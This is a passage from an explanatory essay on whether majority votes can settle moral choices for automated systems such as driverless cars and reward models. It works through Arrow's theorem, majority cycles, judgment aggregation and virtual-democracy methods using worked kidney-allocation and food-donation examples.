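The main objection is that a fair procedure can reach a wrong result. If a majority decides that cars should spare the well-off rather than the homeless, the verdict is wrong even if the count was honest. A defender can reply that a vote may settle what people should do without settling what they should believe. After a fair vote, the losers may have good reason not to sabotage the policy while they campaign to change it, even if they have no reason to think it right. This reply is weakest in cases like this example. If the vote was justified because everyone deserves equal respect, a policy that treats some people's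 lives as worth less violates the same principle. The reply is also weak when the people at risk had no vote, and most pedestrians a driverless car might hit have never visited the Moral Machine.

Who should vote also depends on which of the two readings we adopt. Someone looking for evidence should want voters who judge well and independently, even if the decision will never affect them, while someone looking for a fair settlement should want the people affected to vote, even if they judge badly.

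### Why moral preferences may need different treatment

Both readings assume that the ballots contain moral judgements. Adler compares combining these judgements with combining people's interests, a more familiar problem in economics, and finds that the two require different methods.

Self-interested preferences are the relevant ones for measuring people's well-being, but moral preferences have to be impartial. Suppose car owners vote to protect passengers because they expect to be passengers. Their votes are useful information about what would benefit them, but poor evidence of what is right. If enough people vote this way, the majority verdict shows only which policy suits the larger group. Voters who simply choose between two outcomes don't reveal their reasons, so their answers to a moral question may still be self-interested.

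The other difference is that moral preferences, unlike interests, may not vary in strength. People routinely say that curing someone's chronic headaches would improve their life more than a bigger television would, or that one person is better off than another. Such comparisons make it reasonable to add up gains and losses in well-being. Adler finds no counterpart in ordinary moral talk, where it would be odd to say that if the government regulated factory farms, a believer in animal rights would be "morally better off" than a sceptic. If moral preferences only rank options, as Adler tentatively suggests, counting votes leaves out less information than it would if the voters were reporting their interests.

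This does not prove that majorities determine what is morally better. Adler sets out several conditions on how the ideal advisors' preferences would have to combine. If all the advisors agree, the moral ranking follows them. All advisors have equal weight. How two options compare depends only on what the advisors think of those two. The ranking must also be consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

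Majority rule meets these conditions when there are two options. Adler proves that only the Unanimity Rule meets them when there are three or more and the advisors may disagree in any way. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every advisor thinks so. If one advisor in a million strictly prefers A to B and the rest strictly prefer B to A, neither option is better, and they are not equally good. Adler concedes that this may be too much incomparability to accept and could be a reason to give up the condition about comparing options in pairs.

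### Can a vote replace moral theory?

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is the lack of a formal statement of the true ethical principles, which philosophers have debated for centuries. They borrow from research on algorithmic fairness the idea that, without such principles, one should use an approximation that society agrees on. Since society doesn't agree either, they propose combining people's opinions by voting. The word "approximation" suggests that the vote is an estimate of the true principles, and therefore evidence of what is right. But they describe the winning option as the one that society views as least catastrophic, which would be true even if society were mistaken.

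Seth Baum objects that society has no single view for a machine to find. Somebody first has to make three decisions, each of which is an ethical one.

The first is standing, or who counts. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections usually exclude them. Future generations can't vote, although they may greatly outnumber the living and will bear the effects of today's pollution. Animals can't vote either, which matters if robots take over the management of livestock. The designers can't settle who counts by a vote, because they would first have to decide who votes on it. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote through the votes of men.

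The second is how to measure what people value. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to favour speed if a car records their driving, but energy efficiency if they tell it what they value. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The results ranged from valuing future gains slightly more than present ones to giving them no value, and much of the variation seemed to come from the method of measurement.

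The third is aggregation, or how to combine the answers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, which in effect let people vote as often as they liked. A vocal minority soon taught it obscenities. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this, but it can leave minorities unprotected.

Seth Baum concludes that designers cannot use a vote to avoid ethics, and that a vote at most reduces how far they impose their own views. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They consider a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked, injured child. Removing it protects children's dignity, while keeping it up preserves a historical document that is in the public domain, so one relevant feature favours removal and two favour keeping it. Someone has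 to choose the rule for combining these features. If an option needs at least two features in its favour, only keeping the photograph is permissible. If a single feature against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

A public vote would avoid that choice, but someone would have to choose the voters, the form of the ballot and the voting rule. In Baum and Slavkovik's words, social aggregation "merely relocates" the moral problem. They also argue that some questions should not go to a collective vote. If a person wants their own phone to block nude images, it does not matter what most other people find acceptable.

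One reply from defenders of voting is that a procedure can be easier to agree on than the moral question itself. Two people who will never agree on whether the car should swerve may readily agree that each of them should have one vote. When there are only two options, May's theorem also narrows the choice of voting rule, at least for those who accept its conditions and want to count only the direction of each preference, not its strength. This still leaves open whose preferences should count and how to measure them.

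Another reply is that everyone faces the critics' questions. A designer who programs a car to maximise welfare must also decide whether the welfare of future people counts. Seth Baum makes this point too, and thinks such decisions can matter more than whether the machine follows a vote or a theory. His objection therefore doesn't specially support the designer's own theory.

Noothigattu and colleagues propose voting only as a last resort, when a self-driving car has no technical way to avoid an accident and no law determines what it should do. They also want the system to be able to incorporate ethical principles if people discover them later. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they ask that its moral assumptions be explicit and open to challenge and revision.

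## When do majority verdicts contradict one another?

Suppose a hospital system must choose one of three policies for allocating donated kidneys. Two numbers from 0 to 1 describe each policy. The first is how much priority it gives to young patients, and the second is how much it gives to patients who have waited longest. A lottery settles whatever these priorities leave open. Policy A is (0, 0.5), which means it gives no priority to young patients and half priority to those who have waited longest. Policy B is (1, 0) and policy C is (0.5, 1).

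Ida, Jon and Kim vote. Ida cares only about helping the young and has the weight vector (1, 0). Jon cares only about waiting time and has (0, 1). Kim dislikes both kinds of priority equally, would rather leave everything to the lottery, and has (−0.9, −0.9). The table shows how much higher each voter scores the first policy in a pair than the second.

| Comparison | Feature difference | Ida | Jon | Kim | Majority |
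|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | +0.5 | +0.45 | A wins 2–1 |
| B minus C | (0.5, −1) | +0.5 | −1 | +0.45 | B wins 2–1 |
| C minus A | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.9 | C wins 2–1 |

Kim's first score, for example, is −0.9 × (−1) − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Ida ranks three policies in the order B, C, A; Jon ranks them C, A, B; and Kim ranks them A, B, C. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and Condorcet described it in the 1785 essay that contains the jury theorem.

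A single voter with fixed weights cannot have a cycle. The three feature differences add up to (0, 0), so each person's three scores add up to zero, as the columns show, and cannot all be positive. Majority rule uses only the signs of the scores, so all three majorities can be positive. When they are, no single weight vector can reproduce the three verdicts, which makes them hard to state as a readable rule. Averaging the three vectors produces a consistent ranking, but that ranking reverses two of the three verdicts.

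Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons to give each possible response a score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that such scores, however elaborate, can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

The same cycle can occur with many more voters. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same pattern with three groups of annotators and finds that the cycle persists whenever each group makes up less than half of the population. Any two groups then outnumber the third.

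### When a cycle matters

If the hospital system is choosing only between A and B, the cycle does not affect the result. A wins by two votes to one, and May's argument for majority rule fully applies.

Whichever of the three available policies the system adopts, two-thirds of the voters would rather have a particular alternative. The result can then depend on the order of the votes. If the committee compares A with B and puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with C and A, B wins. The policy that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome.

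A cycle can also matter when nobody faces three options at once. Suppose a driverless car follows the majority in three separate accidents, choosing group A over B in the first, B over C in the second, and C over A in the third. No ranking of the three groups fits all three choices. If majority verdicts are evidence of what is right, at least one of the three is wrong, assuming that "morally better than" cannot form a cycle. A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, question that assumption.

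If a vote is only a way to settle a disagreement fairly, the cycle is less of a problem. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1954 that a group is not a person, so we have no reason to expect its decisions to form a coherent ranking. He even saw an advantage in cycles, because they let different coalitions win at different times. In the kidney example, each voter is on the winning side in two of the three comparisons. But a patient who loses a kidney because of one verdict could fairly complain that the other two verdicts together imply the opposite, and it would be a weak reply to say that different people won that vote.

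### How many options can majority rule handle?

The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura worked out exactly how many options a voting rule can handle without its verdicts contradicting one another. A set of voters is a winning coalition if it can get its way whatever the others do. The Nakamura number of a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. Under majority rule, any two of Ida, Jon and Kim form a winning coalition. Any two winning coalitions share a member, but nobody belongs to all three pairs (Ida and Jon, Jon and Kim, Kim and Ida), so the Nakamura number is three.

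Nakamura proved in 1979 that a voting rule always leaves at least one option undefeated, however people rank the options, if and only if there are fewer options than the rule's Nakamura number. For majority rule, this number is three in groups of three or more people, except in groups of four, where a majority needs three votes and the number is four. Majority rule therefore always leaves an option undefeated when there are two options, but may not when there are three, except in groups of four.

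The more options there are, the larger the majority a rule must require to rule out cycles. It must require more than two-thirds of the vote for three options and more than 90% for ten. But a higher threshold can also leave more comparisons undecided. Each verdict in the kidney example has exactly two-thirds support, so a rule that required more would decide none of the three comparisons. With millions of possible accidents, the threshold that rules out cycles is practically unanimity, which is also what Adler's conditions on moral preferences led to.

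Other rules for ranking three or more options run into a broader obstacle, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Arrow's theorem is that if there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, no rule can turn every profile into a consistent collective ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group prefers X to Y.
- The group's preference between X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y.
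- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority rule meets all three conditions, but its verdicts can form cycles. Any rule that always gives a consistent ranking must break one of the conditions, in practice nearly always the second, independence of irrelevant alternatives. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not rule out methods that also use the strength of people's preferences.

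### Disagreements that cannot produce a cycle

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible profile, but some kinds of disagreement never produce cycles. The economist Duncan Black found the best-known kind in 1948. Suppose the only question is how much priority to give young patients. Each voter has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite level beats every other level, because more than half of the voters want at least that much priority and more than half want at most that much.

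The preferences of Ida, Jon and Kim are not single-peaked on any line. Each policy is somebody's last choice, so whichever one we place in the middle, someone ranks it below the policies at both ends.

Amartya Sen found a more general condition in 1966, called value restriction. It requires that any three options include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks last, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. If this holds and the number of voters is odd, the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking. The kidney example violates the condition because each policy comes first for one voter, second for another and last for the third. But if every voter ranks the same one of three policies either first or last, there is no cycle, however bitterly they disagree about it.

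Majority verdicts cannot form a cycle in two more cases where voters have weight vectors. In the first, the options differ in only one feature, so everyone ranks them in one of two opposite orders, and every majority verdict follows the larger group's order. In the second, one voter has a central weight vector and the rest form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it, so the majority never contradicts the central voter.

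Moral disagreement sometimes fits these patterns. People who agree that age should matter and differ only over how much are close to Black's case. But the Moral Machine's options vary in 23 features, and a person who puts children first, one who puts the law first and one who would rather the car never swerved can easily rank three outcomes as Ida, Jon and Kim do. Discussion may help, since Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean found that people's rankings generally moved closer to being single-peaked after organised deliberation.

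### How often do cycles occur?

If three people rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 (6³) possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. The rate rises to 8.7% with 101 voters and levels off just below 8.8%. Adding options has a much larger effect than adding voters. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, 8.4% of votes on three options had no option that beat all the others, compared with 47.5% of votes on ten options.

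Liu and colleagues extend this kind of result to a model in which some responses are more attractive than others. With at least three voters, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Such a cycle may involve only mediocre responses while another response beats them all. But they also show that the chance that any response beats all the others shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three voters and n responses. That result assumes that the attractiveness of the responses varies within fixed limits. As the number of responses grows, many of them must then be almost equally attractive, and voters' rankings of those are close to random.

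Real elections have far fewer cycles than random rankings. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared 12 models of voter behaviour with actual ranked ballots. The most accurate was a spatial model, in which voters prefer candidates whose positions are close to their own. It implied a cycle in 5% of three-candidate elections with 100 voters, but only 0.06% with 10,000. Of 883 three-candidate contests they extracted from real ballots, 0.7% had a cycle. Adrian Van Deemen collected 37 earlier studies and counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%, but researchers are more likely to write about an election if it has a cycle.

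Majority verdicts are more likely to contradict one another in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs a website for ranked polls, analysed 10,354 nonpolitical ones and found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Researchers often use groups of three or five people to label moral datasets.

Two recent datasets of people's judgements on AI output also come from small electorates, although they concern taste, not morality. In *TasteRoute* (2026), three annotators compared AI-generated videos, and their majorities were cyclic in 7% of the sets of videos. In *TASTE* (2026), designers judged AI-generated graphics on nine criteria, such as typography and colour accuracy. Random rankings would have produced cycles in 21.1% of the 80 comparisons on each criterion. The observed rate was no higher than that on any criterion,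 and significantly lower on four.

A population divided into factions like those of Ida, Jon and Kim should produce more cycles than chance would. *TASTE* therefore attributes the disagreement to individual differences around a weak ranking that the designers share. If moral preferences follow the same pattern, cycles should be rare where a widely shared preference, such as saving more lives, separates the options, and more common where it does not.

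Counts of majority cycles in people's moral judgements are hard to find, partly because of how researchers collect the judgements. Dong and colleagues scale up the kidney example by treating 137 countries as voters, each with 24 weights fitted to its residents' answers on the Moral Machine. They simulate these voters' choices in 10,000 random dilemmas, but each dilemma is a separate pair of outcomes, and a cycle is visible only when voters compare the same three outcomes in all three pairings. Choi and colleagues asked participants to pick a single favourite in four-option dilemmas, and flagged cases without a strict majority for review. These ballots can't reveal a cycle either, because they don't record how people rank the other options.

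A cycle can also arise within one respondent's choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked five widely used language models which of two moral violations was worse, where each violated a different value. The models' choices often fitted no single ranking of the values, even after allowing for randomness. This may happen because a respondent holds several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. A respondent who picked at random among the rankings of Ida, Jon and Kim would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three.

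*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard test for language models. Its "voters" are performance measures such as accuracy and speed, and it counts a subject as cyclic if any three of the six measures produce a cycle among any three models. The figure therefore shows how easily a search can find a cycle, not how often a typical vote produces one.

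### Agreeing on the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Majority verdicts can also contradict one another when nobody ranks three options. Suppose a hospital asks whether heavy drinkers should wait longer for a kidney. Everyone agrees that they should if and only if two moral claims are both true: heavy drinkers are to blame for their illness, and people who are to blame for their illness should wait longer.

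| | Drinkers are to blame | Those to blame should wait longer | Drinkers should wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Petra | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are logically consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it grew out of work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges.

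If a hospital only needs a decision, it can ask voters about the conclusion alone. They reject it by two votes to one, and there is no inconsistency. But the hospital then has no collective reason to give patients, since a majority rejects each possible reason for saying no. It could instead have voters decide on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which would give it a reasoned policy that two of the three voters oppose. Voting on the premises also rewards dishonesty. If Omar falsely denies that drinkers are to blame, that premise is rejected and the policy he opposes fails, even though each question has only two answers.

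Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority rule. No rule can accept every combination of individually consistent answers to questions linked in this way, treat all voters alike and all questions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

The study of such linked questions is called judgment aggregation. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* that most of its well-known rules keep the majority's answers when these are consistent and differ in what they do otherwise. The median rule chooses the consistent set of answers that has the fewest total disagreements with individuals' answers. Adopting all of Lena's answers, all of Omar's or all of Petra's leaves four disagreements, while answering no to everything leaves five, so the rule returns a three-way tie. Botan and colleagues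 also study a rule that minimises the number of disagreements for the person who disagrees most with the result. It gives the same tie here, and they prove that no rule with this aim is strategyproof.

A majority cycle is a contradiction of this kind. Suppose Ida, Jon and Kim are each asked whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether C is better than A. Each person says yes to two of the questions and no to the third, but a majority says yes to each question.

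Separate votes can produce a combination of answers that no voter gave, even when the questions are logically unrelated. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker constructed an example with 13 voters and three proposals. One voter supports all three, three voters support exactly two, and nine support exactly one, split evenly between the proposals. Each proposal fails by seven votes to six, although nobody voted against all three. In California's 1990 election, none of the roughly 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County was on the winning side of all 28 statewide propositions. A car programmed with separate majority verdicts on thousands of dilemmas will almost certainly follow a set of verdicts that no person holds. This makes it harder to describe the whole set as the public's moral view, though it is not a contradiction.

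### Repairing a cycle

When Ida, Jon and Kim have one vote each, no rule that treats voters alike and options alike can single out a winner, because the three policies are in the same position. A rule can distinguish between the policies if the rankings have unequal numbers of supporters. Suppose 40% of voters rank the policies as Ida does, 35% as Jon does and 25% as Kim does. A then beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 75 to 25.

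| Rule | What it selects | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | The option that wins the most pairwise votes | A, B and C tie |
| Minimax | The option whose worst defeat is smallest | B |
| Kemeny | The ranking that goes against the fewest pairwise judgements | B, then C, then A |
| Smith set | The smallest group of options that each beat every option outside it | A, B and C |

All four agree with majority rule when one option beats all the others.

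Copeland's rule ignores margins, so it often ends in a tie and always does in a cycle of three. It becomes more useful with more options, since some will win more contests than others.

Minimax compares the margins of defeat and picks B, whose only loss, by 60 to 40, is narrower than C's by 65 to 35 or A's by 75 to 25. With four or more options, though, minimax can pick a policy that loses every contest. Suppose A, B and C each lose one contest by 67 to 33, while a fourth policy, D, loses to each of them by 51 to 49. Minimax then picks D. Applying minimax only to the options in the Smith set would prevent this.

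The Smith set may contain several options rather than a single winner, and it is best suited to long lists. A food charity with hundreds of possible recipients could use it to discard every recipient that loses to all members of some smaller group, then choose among the rest by another method.

Kemeny's rule chooses the full ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. The order B, C, A agrees with 65 + 75 + 40 = 180 of the 300 pairwise judgements that a hundred voters make, and the next best order, C, A, B, agrees with 170. Finding the best ranking can take a lot of computation, because three options have six possible rankings but ten have 3,628,800. Some algorithms avoid checking them all, but no known method is fast for every large case.

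Kemeny's rule has the strongest justification beyond its use as a tie-breaker. Peyton Young showed in 1988 that if there is a correct ranking and the assumptions of the jury theorem hold equally for every pair of options, the Kemeny ranking is most likely to be correct. Someone who treats votes as evidence therefore has a principled reason to overturn the weakest verdict in the cycle, though the doubts about the jury theorem also apply to this argument.

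Any rule that picks a winner from a cycle breaks Arrow's independence condition. Minimax and Kemeny choose B, but if C becomes unavailable, A beats B by 60 to 40. Choosing A or C instead would cause a similar reversal, because each policy loses to one of the others. A system could avoid reversals by applying the Kemeny ranking to every case, including those with two options. But it would then choose B over A although 60% of voters prefer A, and the argument for majority rule is strongest when there are only two options.

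Strategyproofness is also lost. Under minimax or Kemeny, the 35% who rank the policies C, A, B get B, their last choice. If they pretend to rank A first and C second, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and they get their second choice.

Another approach is to choose by lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes this for training language models, in place of standard methods that work much like a Borda count. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that, on average, no rival would win a majority against the option drawn. Here it selects A with probability 30%, B with 50% and C with 20%. If we draw a policy from this lottery and compare it with any fixed policy, a random voter is equally likely to prefer either. Liu and colleagues show that a related training method mixes several responses exactly when no response beats all the others, and they see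 this as a way to preserve minority preferences. But two patients in identical situations may then receive different treatment, which May's decisiveness condition was meant to rule out.

### Rewriting the rules instead of counting votes

Some contradictions arise because people state their principles too broadly. Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, look for these in sets of if-then rules. One person tells a police robot to call the police if it sees illegal activity. Another tells it to call the parents if a child is responsible. They agree that it should not do both, so the rules clash when the robot catches a child smoking where smoking is forbidden. The proposed repair keeps the rule about children and limits the other to adults, following a legal principle that specific rules override general ones.

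Ozaki and colleagues give a fast algorithm for such repairs and prove that it succeeds if the rules contain no circular chains, redundancy or head-on conflicts. For example, if one person wants the robot to call the police about any illegal activity and another wants it to call the parents about any illegal activity, the rules conflict head-on and there is no exception to add. They think that in such cases the people involved should first consider whether their rules need qualifications.

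The earlier paper suggested the Moral Machine as a next step, because each answer there can be written as a rule, such as "if the passengers are a dog and a cat and the pedestrian is an elderly woman, crash into the barrier". Ozaki, Rehman and Slavkovik took this up in a 2024 follow-up. If a country's majority answers supply its rules, the method can look for exceptions that reconcile one country's rules with another's. However, it does not consider how many people support a rule or an exception, so an exception that one person proposes can narrow a rule that a million people support. The method is therefore more an alternative to majority rule than a repair of it.

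In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) apply a similar idea directly to preferences. For example, one person would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another would do the opposite. A possible middle ground is that saving the first group is at least as good as saving two adults and three children without the dogs. Neither person has to reject this, since the second may have been swayed by the dogs. George and Ozaki prove that a middle ground may not exist and that there may be several incompatible ones. Even when people find one, it may not settle what to do. The middle ground in this example leaves open which of the two original groups to save.

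## Can models of the voters stand in for their votes?

A car with failed brakes has no time to hold a vote, and a food charity's voters would soon tire of voting on every donation. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, named one solution virtual democracy. People judge a limited number of example dilemmas, a computer fits a model to each person's answers, and the models' predictions replace people's votes in new dilemmas. The result reflects what a majority would have chosen only if the models predict people's votes well and the system combines the predictions as a majority vote would.

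### Four steps from answers to decisions

Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system from the Moral Machine's 18 million comparisons, in four steps:

1. Collect pairwise judgements from each voter.
2. Fit a weight vector to each voter's answers, using the Thurstone-Mosteller model and maximum likelihood.
3. Average all the weight vectors into one, which serves as a model of society.
4. When a dilemma arises, apply a voting rule to the preferences that the model of society predicts.

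In the last step, the model gives a probability for every possible ranking of the options. The system treats these probabilities as shares of an imaginary population. If the model gives staying on course a 79% probability of being preferred, then 79% of the imaginary voters prefer it.

Ideally, the imaginary population would contain the same mix of rankings as the real one. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute such a model. They matched the average of the voters' scores instead, and proved that averaging the weights does this best.

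With two options, speed is a weak reason to average the voters' models, which the paper does because a car has only a split second to decide. Each model needs 23 multiplications to produce a choice, so all 1.3 million need about 30 million, which an ordinary processor can do in a few hundredths of a second. A random sample of a few thousand models would also give the right result unless the vote was close.

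### How accurate are the models?

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the fitting step on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. Each dilemma had five options with ten features each. The fitted models produced the same winner as the true ones in 84.3% of dilemmas with 30 answers per voter, and in 92.4% with 100. Doubling the number of features lowered these figures to 74.6% and 88.2%. The Moral Machine's data are harder to fit than any of the simulated data, because they have more features and fewer answers per person.

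A test of the averaging step compared the averaged model's choice with the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in up to 93.9% of the simulated dilemmas. In 3,000 test dilemmas using the models fitted to Moral Machine data, the choices matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

The 98.2% measures how well one model summarises 1.3 million others, not how well any of them predicts people's choices. If the individual models misrepresent people, the average can reproduce those errors perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues could not repeat the test of the fitting step on the real data, because nobody knows which option the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen as a group.

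The vote in this test also differs from majority rule. Noothigattu and colleagues repeatedly drew a voter at random and then drew a choice from that voter's model, so the choice often went against a voter's slight preference. Suppose again that two people favour staying on course by 0.2 and 0.3, and a third favours swerving by 0.9. The majority prefers staying, but their models give staying probabilities of 58%, 62% and 18%. The average is 46%, so swerving wins. Averaging the weights also favours swerving, so this would count as a success in the test.

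More answers per person would improve the models. Another remedy, from later work by Richard Kim and colleagues, is to assume that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model is also fitted to other people's answers. This improves predictions, but it pulls the model of someone who gave few answers towards the typical view, a drawback if that person is a dissenter.

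Neither remedy helps if people don't decide by adding up weighted features. Some people who compare kidney patients consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many, but a weighted sum must give three dependents three times the effect of one. Other people count how many features favour each patient. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fits models that first learn how a person simplifies each feature and then combine the simplified features. These models predicted kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models did.

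Researchers can test predictions of a group's preferences when the group has answered enough questions itself. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers compared pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of the answers predicted the rest better than a rule that assumed people always favour their own side's proposals. Using the models to fill in missing answers from a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. The models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now far out of date, so current ones may well do better. But the experiment concerned policies, not moral dilemmas, and it supports using models to extend real votes more than to replace them.

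### When every reasonable rule agrees

Once the system has a single model of society, it still needs a voting rule for the fourth step. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that almost any rule will do. Their Theorem 4.1 applies to a society that follows either the Thurstone-Mosteller model or the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to full rankings. In such a society, the option with the highest typical score (its score before random error) wins or ties for first under every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule.

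Anonymity means the same as in May's theorem. With more than two options, neutrality means that if the options swap names, the names in the result swap in the same way and nothing else changes. Monotonicity means that if a winning option moves up in some people's rankings, it still wins and no losing option becomes a winner. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and minimax all meet these conditions.

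The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Option X swap-dominates option Y if every ranking that puts X above Y is at least as common as the same ranking with X and Y swapped. The table shows 60 people whose rankings of three options follow a Plackett-Luce model exactly.

| X above Y | People | X and Y swapped | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 20 | Y, X, Z | 15 |
| X, Z, Y | 10 | Y, Z, X | 5 |
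| Z, X, Y | 6 | Z, Y, X | 4 |

X swap-dominates Y because the number on the left is larger in every row.

Suppose a rule nevertheless selected Y and rejected X. Let five people in the first row, five in the second and two in the third switch from the ranking on the left to the one on the right. Every switch moves Y up and X down, so by monotonicity Y still wins and X still loses. But the two columns of numbers have swapped, which is the same as exchanging the names X and Y. By neutrality, X must win and Y must lose, a contradiction.

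In both models, an option with a higher typical score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. Both add independent errors of the same shape to every option's typical score. Suppose the typical scores of X and Y are 1 and 0. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, with the scale used earlier, actual scores of 1.2 for X and 0.1 for Y are about nine times as probable as 0.1 for X and 1.2 for Y. For any other two different scores, X is also more likely to have the higher one and Y the lower than the reverse, although the ratio varies. A ranking with X above Y is therefore always at least as probable as its swapped version.

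A society like this cannot have a majority cycle. Across all rows of the table, 36 people prefer X to Y and 24 prefer Y to X. In general, if one option swap-dominates another, at least half of the people prefer the first option. The majorities therefore follow the order of the typical scores, which cannot contain a cycle.

Removing a losing option cannot change the winner either if the rule is the Borda count or Copeland's rule, though it can in other populations. Suppose half of the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. X wins the Borda count, but if U and V become unavailable and the voters' preferences stay the same, Y wins.

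The theorem avoids Arrow's result by assuming that everyone's preferences are random variations on one set of scores. Ida, Jon and Kim's preferences don't fit this assumption. One of them ranks the three kidney policies A, B, C and nobody ranks them B, A, C, so B does not swap-dominate A. Another ranks them B, C, A and nobody ranks them A, C, B, so A does not swap-dominate B either.

The choice of voting rule is therefore easy only because the averaging step has already removed the disagreement between voters. Kahng and colleagues make a similar point and warn that this step may significantly reduce accuracy.

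### Averaging three voters

Ida, Jon and Kim have the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.9, −0.9), so their average is about (0.033, 0.033). With the average weights, policy A scores 0.017, policy B 0.033 and policy C 0.050.

| Comparison | Majority | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, by 2–1 | B |
| B or C | B, by 2–1 | C |
| C or A | C, by 2–1 | C |

Averaging reverses two of the three verdicts, although the ranking C, A, B would reverse only one.

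The result also depends on how strongly Kim feels. If Kim's weights were −1.1 instead of −0.9, Kim would still vote the same way in all three comparisons. But the average would become (−0.033, −0.033), and the collective ranking would reverse from C, B, A to A, B, C, which is Kim's own ranking.

The averaged model also hides how much the voters disagree. Ida and Jon each prefer C to A with a probability of 69%, while Kim prefers A with a probability of 82%. The averaged model gives a probability of only 51% that C is preferred, as it would if every voter were almost indifferent.

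These reversals may be uncommon in practice, since visitors to the Moral Machine largely agreed on saving more people and sparing the young. Where groups disagree, averaging can also hurt minorities. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing the single average with a few models that represent different kinds of voters. This might be more accurate, but Theorem 4.1 would no longer apply, so the choice of voting rule would matter again.

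### Winning pairs or ranking higher

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) studies two less demanding ways for one option to be better than another. An option has pairwise-majority dominance over another if at least as many people prefer it as prefer the other. It has position dominance if at least as many people rank it first as rank the other first, and the same holds for the top two, the top three, and so on down the ranking.

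The two can disagree even when there is no cycle. Fioravanti and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work in which eleven voters rank three options. Suppose the options are places to send a food donation.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shelter | Pantry | School |
| 2 | Pantry | Shelter | School |
| 3 | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| 2 | School | Shelter | Pantry |

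The shelter beats both the pantry and the school by six votes to five. But five people rank the pantry first, compared with four for the shelter, and nine rank it in their top two, compared with eight for the shelter. The pantry therefore wins the Borda count by 14 points to 12.

Fioravanti and colleagues call a rule efficient if, whenever it selects an option, it also selects every option that dominates that one. When dominance is defined by pairwise majorities and people may rank the options in any way, Kemeny's rule, minimax and several other well-known rules are not efficient, because the majorities can form cycles. For position dominance, every rule that awards points by rank is efficient, as long as a lower place never earns more points than a higher one.

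When a society follows a random utility model with independent errors, both kinds of dominance put the options in the same order for many common error distributions, including the normal, so rules of both types select the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues argue that this agreement helps a designer justify the system's decision. But the strength of that justification depends on how well the model fits the voters. No such model fits the eleven voters above exactly, and a designer who fitted one anyway would not learn that the choice between the shelter and the pantry depends on the rule.

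### Which rules survive prediction errors?

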